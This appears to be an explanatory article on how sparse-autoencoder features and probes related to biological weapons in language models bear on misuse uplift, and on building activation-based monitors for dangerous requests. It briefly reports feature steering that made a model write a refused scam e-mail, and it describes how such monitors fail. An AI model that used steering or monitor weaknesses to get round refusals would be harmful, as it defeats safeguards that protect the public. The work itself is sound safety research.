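# Features related to biological weapons in language models, and what they show about misuse risk

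## What a feature is, what uplift is, and why one does not imply the other

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, contains a feature that responds to text about developing biological weapons. A feature is a direction in the numbers a model computes as it reads, and it tends to respond to a single concept that a person can name. Finding this feature does not by itself show that the model is dangerous.

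The researchers who found features related to biological weapons wrote that the mere existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a more useful question is when the features become active. An evaluator deciding whether a company can safely release a model mostly wants to know about uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a safe stand-in for it, with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Uplift is measured on people, so inferring it from features measured in a network takes several steps, each of which can fail.

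### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A list of n numbers can be treated as a vector in n-dimensional space, so an activation has a direction. Much interpretability research (the study of the inner workings of these networks) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts in the text at that point.

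A space of n dimensions holds at most n directions at right angles to one another, but a model trained on much of the internet would benefit from representing far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, so reading one feature also picks up a little of any overlapping feature that is active. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that arranged the surplus features in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons, though they thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

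Superposition works because most concepts are absent from most text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features share a single number, equal to the first minus the second. Each feature is independently "on" (1) with probability p and otherwise "off" (0). A positive number means the first is on, and a negative number means the second is on. The code fails only when both are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each concept appears in one token in a hundred, the code fails on one token in ten thousand.

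### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Nobody gives the researcher a list of the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to work them out by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. It takes an activation x and computes two things:

`f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)`

`x' = W_dec f(x) + b_dec`

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f(x) has one entry for each feature, giving the strength with which that feature is present, and it usually has many times more entries than x. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, the two b terms are learned offsets, and x' is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

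`L = ‖x − x'‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)`

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how much it counts. This form assumes every column of W_dec has length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each strength by the length of its column, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token.

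Suppose a layer has only two dimensions and the model has to represent three concepts: disease, weapons and cooking. Shi and colleagues analyse this arrangement without the names. Place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

- disease: (1, 0)
- weapons: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the SAE uses these directions in both matrices, with the offsets at zero. A token about disease alone, at strength 2, has the activation (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves strengths of 2, 0 and 0, and the SAE rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. Two dimensions can hold three concepts without error as long as only one is present at a time.

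The same activation also shows why the penalty is needed. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 3, 1 and 1 reconstruct (2, 0) with the same error as strengths of 2, 0 and 0. The penalty is 5λ for the first set and 2λ for the second, so the total loss is lower for the second, which is also the one a person would recognise as "this is about disease".

If disease and weapons appear together at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The SAE computes strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it reconstructs only half of the activation. If all three concepts appear equally, the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a token about none of them, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

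The example assumes that the SAE has the right directions from the start. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training finds them. They generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions and trained four SAE designs on these activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs captured about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all those of the most frequent features. Discussion of biological weapons makes up a very small part of ordinary text, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still have no feature for the topic.

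### Features without labels, probes with them

With an SAE the label comes last. Training produces the directions, and afterwards a person or another language model reads the texts on which a given feature is strongest and proposes a description. A linear probe reverses the order. The researcher chooses a concept, gathers examples, marks each one (say, harmful or harmless), and trains a simple classifier on the activations:

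`probability of harmful = σ(w · x + b)`

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training chooses w and b to match the labels. The vector w is a direction in the same space as the columns of W_dec, so a probe differs from an SAE feature in how the researcher finds the direction. This leads to different likely errors. The description of an SAE feature can be too broad or wrong, while a probe may detect writing style or length instead of danger if those also separate the two sets of examples.

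Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs work better when nobody knows the relevant concept in advance than when somebody does. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using SAE features failed to beat classifiers using the activations directly. They attribute this to the information lost when an SAE rebuilds an activation. Some evidence does favour SAEs. Templeton and colleagues built directions by subtracting activations for a few negative examples from activations for a few positive ones. They could not interpret these directions, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model (that is, change its output by pushing its activations along the direction). However, they used only a handful of examples per concept, and a serious probe would have many more. An evaluator can name biological weapons as a concept beforehand, so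 a probe is the natural first tool for recognising the topic. An SAE is more useful for finding what else the model represents alongside it.

A poor probe result does not show that the concept is missing. In the code where two features share one number, the best linear readout explains half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. When p is 0.01, a readout that uses ReLU explains about 99%, so the code contains information that a linear probe cannot recover.

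### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is a difference between two conditions:

`uplift = performance with the model − performance without it`

Measured uplift depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of people complete a stand-in task with no aid, 30% with the internet, and 36% with the internet and a model. The uplift is 31 percentage points compared with no aid, and 6 compared with the internet alone. A person planning harm already has a search engine, so the smaller figure describes what releasing the model would add. Anthropic says it uses internet-only control groups in its own trials because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) likewise define uplift relative to public tools alone (CBRN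 stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They point out that measuring uplift takes more than observing that a model can produce harmful output.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, instead of as a difference. This makes results comparable across tasks with different scoring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports its main result this way: novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A ratio alone can mislead. A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but an evaluator would not be equally worried by them. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest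 scrutiny. This seems sensible for a large trial, but in a small one the control group may have had no successes just by chance.

Organisations use "uplift" differently, so its meaning needs checking wherever it appears. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to improvement from one model version to the next, with no people involved. The same paper warns of contamination, where members of the control group use a model without permission. If the model helps people with the task, contamination shrinks the measured gap between the groups and makes the model look safer than it is.

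Uplift also depends on who uses the model. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. The same model might help them much more than it would help a professional virologist, or much less. A feature's strength f_i(x), however, depends only on the text once the model and the SAE are fixed. An evaluator could change the participants, the task or the control group and get a different uplift figure without changing any of the model's features.

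### Five claims inside "the model is dangerous"

People who say a model is dangerous because of what it contains may be making any of five claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model represents the topic. | Features and probes bear on this, if they respond to the topic in varied wording and stay quiet on neighbouring topics. |
| The model holds accurate hazardous knowledge. | Questions with known answers bear on this, such as WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for such knowledge. |
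| The model will state that knowledge. | Tests of its outputs bear on this, with its safeguards in place and with people trying hard to defeat them. |
| A person does better with the model. | Controlled trials that compare people with and without it bear on this. |
| Harm becomes more likely. | Trial results bear on this only together with evidence about who would attempt harm, what else stands in their way and which safeguards would stop them. |

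A model can represent biological weapons without containing much hazardous information about them. News reports, histories and arms-control treaties all discuss these weapons. A model also needs to recognise the subject to refuse requests about it. Templeton and colleagues found that when Claude 3 Sonnet declined a question about making an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harmful content. A feature for a dangerous topic can therefore help a model behave safely.

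A clear label is also weaker evidence of learning than it appears. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, automatic descriptions of the features scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained models. But features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models were less tied to single tokens. A feature that responds to an idea across many phrasings is therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact. Shi and colleagues set out six levels of claim about a feature, from "the activations carry this information" up to "this account predicts what the network will do in new cases". Even the highest level is a claim about the network, not about a person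 using it.

A model can also know more than it discloses. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well three language models rank correct answers to factual questions when judged by their internal activations and by their outputs. Every model showed more knowledge by the internal measure, with an average relative gap of 40%. The questions covered ordinary facts, so the figure does not transfer directly to hazardous biology. Still, a model's failure to give an answer is weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer, and internal evidence can reveal knowledge that its outputs don't show.

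A model may also give accurate information that doesn't help the user, who might have found it by searching or might be unable to act on it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) stresses tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually gain only through years of practice. Few public studies have tested whether a model can pass it on. Users can also fail to make full use of a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models working alone often did better than the novices who had access to them.

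The step from uplift to harm is the hardest to test because no ethical trial can include the real task. Researchers use proxies instead, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the claim about harm in the title of their RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Supporting that claim requires evidence about people who might attempt an attack and the obstacles they would meet, which a model's activations and a volunteer's trial score do not provide.

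## Finding features related to biological weapons and checking what they represent

When Templeton and colleagues published their study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, SAEs had been used mainly on much smaller language models, and it was unclear whether they would work on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from one layer halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs' training text resembled Claude's pretraining text and contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with users.

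The largest SAE contained a feature labelled "Developing biological weapons". The paper prints five short extracts from the twenty texts that activate it most. They are general remarks about the threat, for example that an attack would be hard to detect or that many disease-causing agents could serve as weapons, and they read more like news articles and forum posts than technical documents. An appendix describes the same feature as "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons", which fits the extracts better. An evaluator could take the first label as a sign that the model knows how to develop such weapons, but any model trained on newspapers would probably have a feature for discussion of the threat.

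The appendix lists eight other features about biological threats, seven from the largest SAE and one from the smallest. Their subjects include terrorist use, accidental releases and smallpox, and two have almost the same description, about viruses altered to spread more easily. Large SAEs often divide a topic in this way. For example, a single San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature SAE corresponds to two features in the 4-million-feature SAE and eleven in the 34-million-feature one. An evaluator who examines only the feature with the most alarming description therefore misses part of how the model represents the topic.

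A feature can respond reliably to a topic and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, Templeton and colleagues steered the model with some of their features. When they held a feature for scam e-mails at a high value, Claude wrote a scam e-mail it would normally refuse to write. They published no such result for the biological-weapons feature, and none of the seven successful cases in their appendix, which compares feature steering with another method, concerns biology. The published evidence shows what text activates the biological-weapons feature, but the feature's effect on Claude's answers is unknown.

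### Searching millions of features

Nobody can read through 34 million features, so Templeton and colleagues searched them, mainly by giving the model a single prompt about a concept and listing the features that activated most strongly on a chosen token. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included a feature for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks in general. However, the strongest features on a prompt often concern syntax or punctuation.

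Using several prompts removes much of this clutter. The researcher keeps only the features that are active on every prompt about the concept and inactive on a set of contrasting prompts. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a treaty summary, a newspaper report and a scene from a thriller, all about biological weapons, and finds 40 features active on all three. She then drops every feature that is also active on a report about chemical weapons or a hospital leaflet about infection, leaving 3. The choice of contrasting prompts determines which features she can rule out, so if she had contrasted only with cookery recipes, features for weapons in general and disease in general would have remained too.

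Automated labels let researchers search for features by word. In the scoring method that Peng and colleagues describe, a language model marks further texts for the proposed concept, and the researcher measures how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) encountered over-broad labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* when they asked a language model to write new texts that would activate a given feature. In early trials, adding the automated label to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

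Once a researcher has found one relevant feature, its neighbours are natural candidates for others. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after each is scaled to length 1. Templeton and colleagues found that the neighbourhood of an immunology feature contained groups of features for particular diseases, weakened immune systems and vaccines. A group farther away was for legal and social immunity, a different subject that uses the same word. A neighbour therefore needs the same checks as any other candidate.

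Attribution starts from the model's output instead of its input. The researcher picks two possible next tokens and estimates how much each feature pushes the model towards one over the other:

`attribution of feature i = f_i(x) × (d_i · g)`

Here f_i(x) is the feature's strength, d_i is its direction, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference between the two tokens changes as the activation moves. For example, a feature with strength 4 whose direction has a dot product of 0.05 with g would have an attribution of 0.2. A feature with strength 1 and a dot product of 0.6 would have an attribution of 0.6, so the weaker feature would matter more to the answer.

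Such differences can be large in practice. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The feature for California was among the five that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento", but it was only the 97th strongest on the prompt. Only three of the ten strongest features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts attribution revealed nothing interesting.

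Researchers also used attribution to find the general harm feature behind Claude's refusal to explain how to make a drug. That feature responds to text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. If refusals about biology work the same way, a search limited to biological features would miss the feature that matters most for the refusal. The analysis covered only one prompt, which was about drugs, so an evaluator would need to repeat it on biological requests.

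### Why the existence of a feature is weak evidence

Templeton and colleagues give three reasons for caution about the mere existence of these features. Training on varied text should produce them, because such text often describes betrayal, flattery and killer robots. Models already show traces of the corresponding behaviour, especially when users get around their safeguards, so it is not surprising to find matching features inside them. And knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The researchers add that they have not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

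Bayes' rule makes the first of these reasons precise. Write the odds that a model is dangerous, in the sense of giving real uplift, as the probability that it is divided by the probability that it is not. Finding a feature changes the odds as follows:

`new odds = old odds × P(feature | dangerous) / P(feature | not dangerous)`

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of dangerous models and 97% of models that are not dangerous have a feature for discussion of biological weapons. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so an evaluator who finds the feature in a model should raise her estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from, say, 20% to 20.3%. The finding is very weak evidence because she would have expected it whether or not the model was dangerous.

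A feature that responded to correct technical statements but not to incorrect ones could be much stronger evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge, because such a feature would be hard to explain in a model without it. Features that track a topic call for the most caution, and the published extracts suggest that the biological-weapons feature is one of these. Templeton and colleagues found that some other features responded both to discussion of a concept and to instances of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, was active on essays about insecure code and on insecure code itself. The researchers did not report a comparable test for biology.

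The researchers also hoped to learn which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2024 paper suggests, only as an example of what future work might show, that the answer could support a claim that suppressing certain features gives high assurance against such advice.

### Does the feature respond only to its topic?

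Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, which statisticians would call precision. In medicine, specificity instead means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. To measure specificity in their sense, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features with simple meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The ratings ran from 0, where the text has nothing to do with the label, to 3, where the label fits cleanly. The labels fit strong activations very well and weak ones less well.

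How much weak activations matter is disputed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online in 2024, notes that they are far more common than strong ones. Judging by eye from the published graph, it estimates that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is strong enough to deserve its name in under 10% of the cases where it is active, and that the typical active case has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that setting very weak ones to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. That seems a good defence of the label as a description of what the feature does at full strength. It helps less if the feature is used as an alarm, because, as the critique notes, a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one misses real cases.

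Templeton and colleagues did not publish specificity scores for the biological-weapons feature, so whether it also responds to vaccine research is an open question. Part of the answer depends on which of the two published labels an evaluator has in mind:

| Text that activates the feature | If the label is "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" | If the label is "Developing biological weapons" |
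|---|---|---|
| News report on an arms-control meeting | Correct | False alarm |
| History of a state weapons programme | Correct | Partly correct |
| Paper on a vaccine for a dangerous virus | False alarm | False alarm |
| Request for help in making a weapon | Unclear | Correct |

The same feature, responding to the same texts, could score well under one label and badly under the other. An evaluator who reads that a feature is "highly specific" should therefore check what the scorer counted as a match, and whether the test included harmless texts that resemble dangerous ones, because almost any biological feature will be inactive on texts about cooking or football.

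### Does it respond to all relevant text?

Sensitivity, or recall, is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. In one basic check, they found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. They left further checks of sensitivity to future work.

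A feature with good specificity can still have poor sensitivity. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts concern biological weapons, and a feature is active on 40 texts, of which 38 are relevant. The feature misses the other 62 relevant texts.

- Precision is 38/40, or 95%.
- Recall is 38/100, or 38%.

A researcher who reads only the texts that activate the feature sees 38 relevant texts and 2 irrelevant ones, and reasonably calls it the biological-weapons feature. She doesn't see the other 62 relevant texts, which don't activate it. Now suppose that 50 of those 62 concern one disease, and that a second feature responds to these and to 5 irrelevant texts. The SAE then covers the topic fairly well with the two features combined, although neither does so alone. Together they are active on 95 texts, of which 88 are relevant, so precision is about 93% and recall is 88%.

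SAE training can create this pattern. The sparsity penalty encourages the SAE to use few features at once, so a general feature may be inactive wherever a more specific one is active. Researchers call this feature absorption. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that is inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. Reading the texts that most strongly activate the general biological-weapons feature in Claude 3 Sonnet cannot show whether it is similarly inactive on some texts about smallpox, for instance.

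Tian and colleagues developed a way to measure sensitivity across thousands of features. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it and asked for 10 new texts with the same properties. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. They didn't give the language model a written label for the feature, because a bad label could have caused a failure even if the feature was good.

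The main test used an SAE with about 1 million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 could be tested, and most scored well on sensitivity. But among the 1,347 tested features that looked easiest to interpret, those whose automated labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) at 0.2 or less. In this sample, features with clear labels usually had decent sensitivity, but not always.

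Some generated texts might have failed to activate a feature because they didn't resemble the original examples. To check this, people compared texts with real activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed texts looked unrelated. So in most of the failures, the feature seems not to have responded to text that closely resembled its real activating examples.

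Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with about 1 million. Larger SAEs represent finer concepts, but on average their features detect those concepts less reliably. In a comparison of seven SAE designs, the basic ReLU design consistently had low sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues used that design for Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. The size and design of their SAEs are both reasons to doubt that the biological-weapons feature responds to all relevant text, though the models and training differ too much to quantify that doubt.

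The study probably understates the problem for dangerous topics, or at least does not measure it. Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and a feature for biological weapons may well be too rare in ordinary text to meet that threshold. They also excluded features that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Together, the two rules removed 79% of the features in the SAEs with 1 million features.

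### Why a missing feature does not show missing knowledge

Besides checking the specificity and sensitivity of individual features, researchers can test an SAE's completeness, meaning how many of the model's concepts it has features for. Templeton and colleagues tested this with the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name many streets in a lot of them. The researchers gave the model prompts about each borough, generated labels for the five strongest features, and had a person judge whether any label singled out that borough. Even in the largest SAE, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model also knew of the remaining 40% or so, so failing to find a feature for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks knowledge of it.

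An SAE is more likely to have a feature for a concept that appears often in the training text. Common chemical elements almost always had their own features, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Across elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of working features. Many features in a large SAE are "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the SAE with 34 million features, about 65% were dead. That left about 12 million working features, so a concept would have needed to appear about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an SAE would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

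This is a serious problem for anyone using features to judge uplift, because the biological features that SAEs are best at finding are the least useful for this. News and fiction often mention biological weapons, so a broad feature for the topic is easy to find. A technical fact that might provide uplift could appear in only a handful of documents, so it is much less likely to have its own feature.

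Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. With existing methods, they wrote, getting them all would take much more computing power than training the model itself had. A bigger SAE would help, but it could not settle the question of missing knowledge, for several reasons:

- **Combination.** A model can represent a concept with several broader features. "Large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City, without any feature for the city.
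- **Location.** The study covered one layer. Information that the model works out later, or spreads across layers, may not show up there.
- **Reconstruction error.** The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, which leaves up to 35% that no feature describes.
- **Search.** The feature may exist but have a misleading label, or the evaluator's prompts may not activate it.

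A second SAE also might not find the same features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the paper's list of 22 safety-related features from the smallest SAE with its list from the largest. By the author's informal count, only 7 recurred. These included a feature for discussion of biological weapons, but not one for steps in building a nuclear weapon. A commenter replied that the published lists are probably not exhaustive, and gave an 80% chance of finding at least some of the missing features in the larger SAE, given access to Anthropic's tools. This objection seems right. Nobody has demonstrated that the SAEs are consistent, but a count based on two lists of selected examples can't show that they are inconsistent.

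Failing to find a feature for a piece of knowledge should do little to change an evaluator's view of whether the model has it. Questions with known answers test this directly, and they don't depend on whether an SAE has learned a separate direction for that knowledge.

### Feature sets for open models

Outsiders cannot run new texts through Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs, but they can do so for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers set during training). *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes SAEs that the interpretability company Goodfire released for these two Meta models. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring features, supports the set for the larger model, with automated labels and a tool that lists the strongest features on any prompt. An evaluator could use these resources to run many of the checks above, for example by comparing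 a feature's strength on texts about weapons history and vaccine research.

The public sets are incomplete, however, because Goodfire removed harmful features before release. It removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, but these figures include dead features, so they do not show how many were hazardous. According to its safety overview, the company filters out features associated with harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Biological weapons would plausibly fall under the first category, but the company does not name them. It says that most of the harm in these smaller models involved graphic descriptions of criminal content from the chat conversations used to train the SAEs. Safety researchers can request access to the removed features, according to the model card for the 70B set.

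Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides a much broader set of SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). It also provides transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate part of the model's computation instead of rebuilding an activation. Covering every layer removes one limit of the Claude study, but not the problem of rare concepts. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the suite comprehensive and presents it as a way to audit models and develop defences against misuse.

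It is reasonable to consider withholding hazardous features, because anyone who can use a feature to detect a topic can also try to steer with it, and a labelled feature saves that person the work of finding one. But deleting a feature from a published SAE does not change the model, whose weights are still public. Someone with enough skill and computing power can train another SAE, or a linear probe for the same concept. Goodfire itself does not believe that releasing SAEs for current open models meaningfully affects risk. If that is right, withholding features also prevents little harm, and it removes the ones that outside evaluators most need to study. Giving researchers access on request seems a sensible compromise.

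Because Goodfire withheld some features, an evaluator who searches the public Llama set for biological weapons and finds nothing cannot tell whether the SAE never learned such a feature or Goodfire removed it. Before drawing any conclusion, she would need to ask the company or train her own SAE on text that contains more biology.

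## Using features to detect dangerous biological requests

A single feature is an unreliable way to detect dangerous requests, because it can fail to activate on much of the text about its topic and can activate on related harmless text. A classifier can combine many features, or use the activations directly, and learn from labelled examples which patterns go with dangerous requests. The model already computes its activations to produce an answer, so checking them takes little extra compute. This check and other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, may miss different requests, in which case using both would catch more of them.

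### Anthropic's experiment with bioweapons prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared two ways of separating harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. Dictionary learning is the family of methods that includes SAEs. The researchers asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, so small differences deserve little weight.

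Both classifiers used the linear-probe formula. One took the activation from the model's middle layer as input, and the other took the strengths of the SAE features computed from that activation. Training penalised large weights in both. The feature classifier's penalty grew with the absolute size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero and leaves a shorter list of features that a person can read. The activation classifier's penalty grew with the squares of the weights, which shrinks them but removes few.

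Each feature has an activation at every token, but the classifier needs one input for the whole prompt. The last-token method uses only the activations at the final token, where the model has processed the entire prompt. Maximum pooling uses each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. If a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 6, 0 and 1, the last-token method gives 1 and maximum pooling gives 6.

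Bricken and colleagues trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several synthetic datasets and one human-written dataset. On the synthetic data, features with maximum pooling did as well as activations or slightly better, both in a small 18-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet. On the human data, the last-token method did better than maximum pooling, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the activations slightly outperformed the features. The researchers were not sure why, but maximum pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and so more chances to learn quirks of the synthetic text. The features had no clear advantage on the human data, which is probably the better guide to how a monitor would perform because real requests come mostly from people.

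Adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved the feature classifier on every dataset except the human one. If the language model had been trained on conversations with markers for each speaker's turn, the SAE and the classifier needed the same markers. The SAEs in the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on no conversations in Claude's format, so they might be a weak basis for a classifier of users' requests.

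Features outperformed activations most clearly on a dataset that the researchers had translated into other languages and encodings. With an SAE trained on 90% biology text, the feature classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the activation classifier. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so the feature classifier misordered about 4 in every 100 such pairs and the activation classifier about 10. In one example, the activation classifier changed its label for a question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was written in texting shorthand, while the feature classifier correctly labeled both versions harmless.

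The SAE leaves part of each activation, the residual, unexplained. Where features did worse than activations, adding the residual closed the gap. Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as either. Bricken and colleagues suggested, without investigating further, that the sparsity penalty makes an SAE understate each feature's strength, which leaves traces of the features in the residual. Whatever the cause, a person who reads only the named features misses some of the information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

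The researchers also tried decision trees for users who value clarity over accuracy. These trees classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions about its features. They did worse than the main classifiers, but with a simplified tree that uses three features, one of which responds to mentions of dangerous pathogens, a reviewer can see exactly why a prompt caused an alert.

### An irrelevant cue in the training data

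Because each feature has its own weight, Bricken and colleagues could see which ones the classifier relied on and read the text that activated them. One feature counted strongly towards "harmless", although it had nothing to do with whether a request was dangerous. The classifier had learned to use it because it was active on 10 to 15% of prompts in several of the synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but not on the human one, as one would expect if the pattern was an accident of the synthetic data.

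A cue like this weakens both kinds of classifier, because the activations contain it too. Testing on held-out data would not have revealed the problem, since the held-out prompts came from the same source and contained the same cue. An evaluator who receives a monitor's test results should therefore ask whether the test prompts came from a different source than the training prompts.

### Do features beat ordinary probes?

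*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the evaluation on 113 datasets that Peng and colleagues cite against using SAEs for known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues chose conditions in which they thought readable features should help: little training data, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

Their main comparison tests whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of other methods improves results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. This guards against trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAEs lowered the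 average score slightly. SAEs did not consistently improve scores in the harder conditions either.

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why Bricken and colleagues had found a small advantage. SAE classifiers that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Maximum pooling raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had pooled the activations too, by taking the maximum of each number in the list. That is a weak baseline, because a single number in an activation, unlike a feature, usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

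`score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t)`, where `a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s)`

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The learned vector q sets how much each token counts, and v sets what it contributes to the score. When this probe was included among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The researchers did not have Anthropic's bioweapons data, so features may still have a real advantage on that data, but the result gives reason to expect that a better baseline would have shrunk the advantage.

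One of their examples qualifies the result on translated text. A feature for the phrase "living room" identified sentences containing the phrase with a ROC AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Whether features work across languages evidently depends on the SAE and the concept, so an evaluator would need to test a monitor in the languages that users write in.

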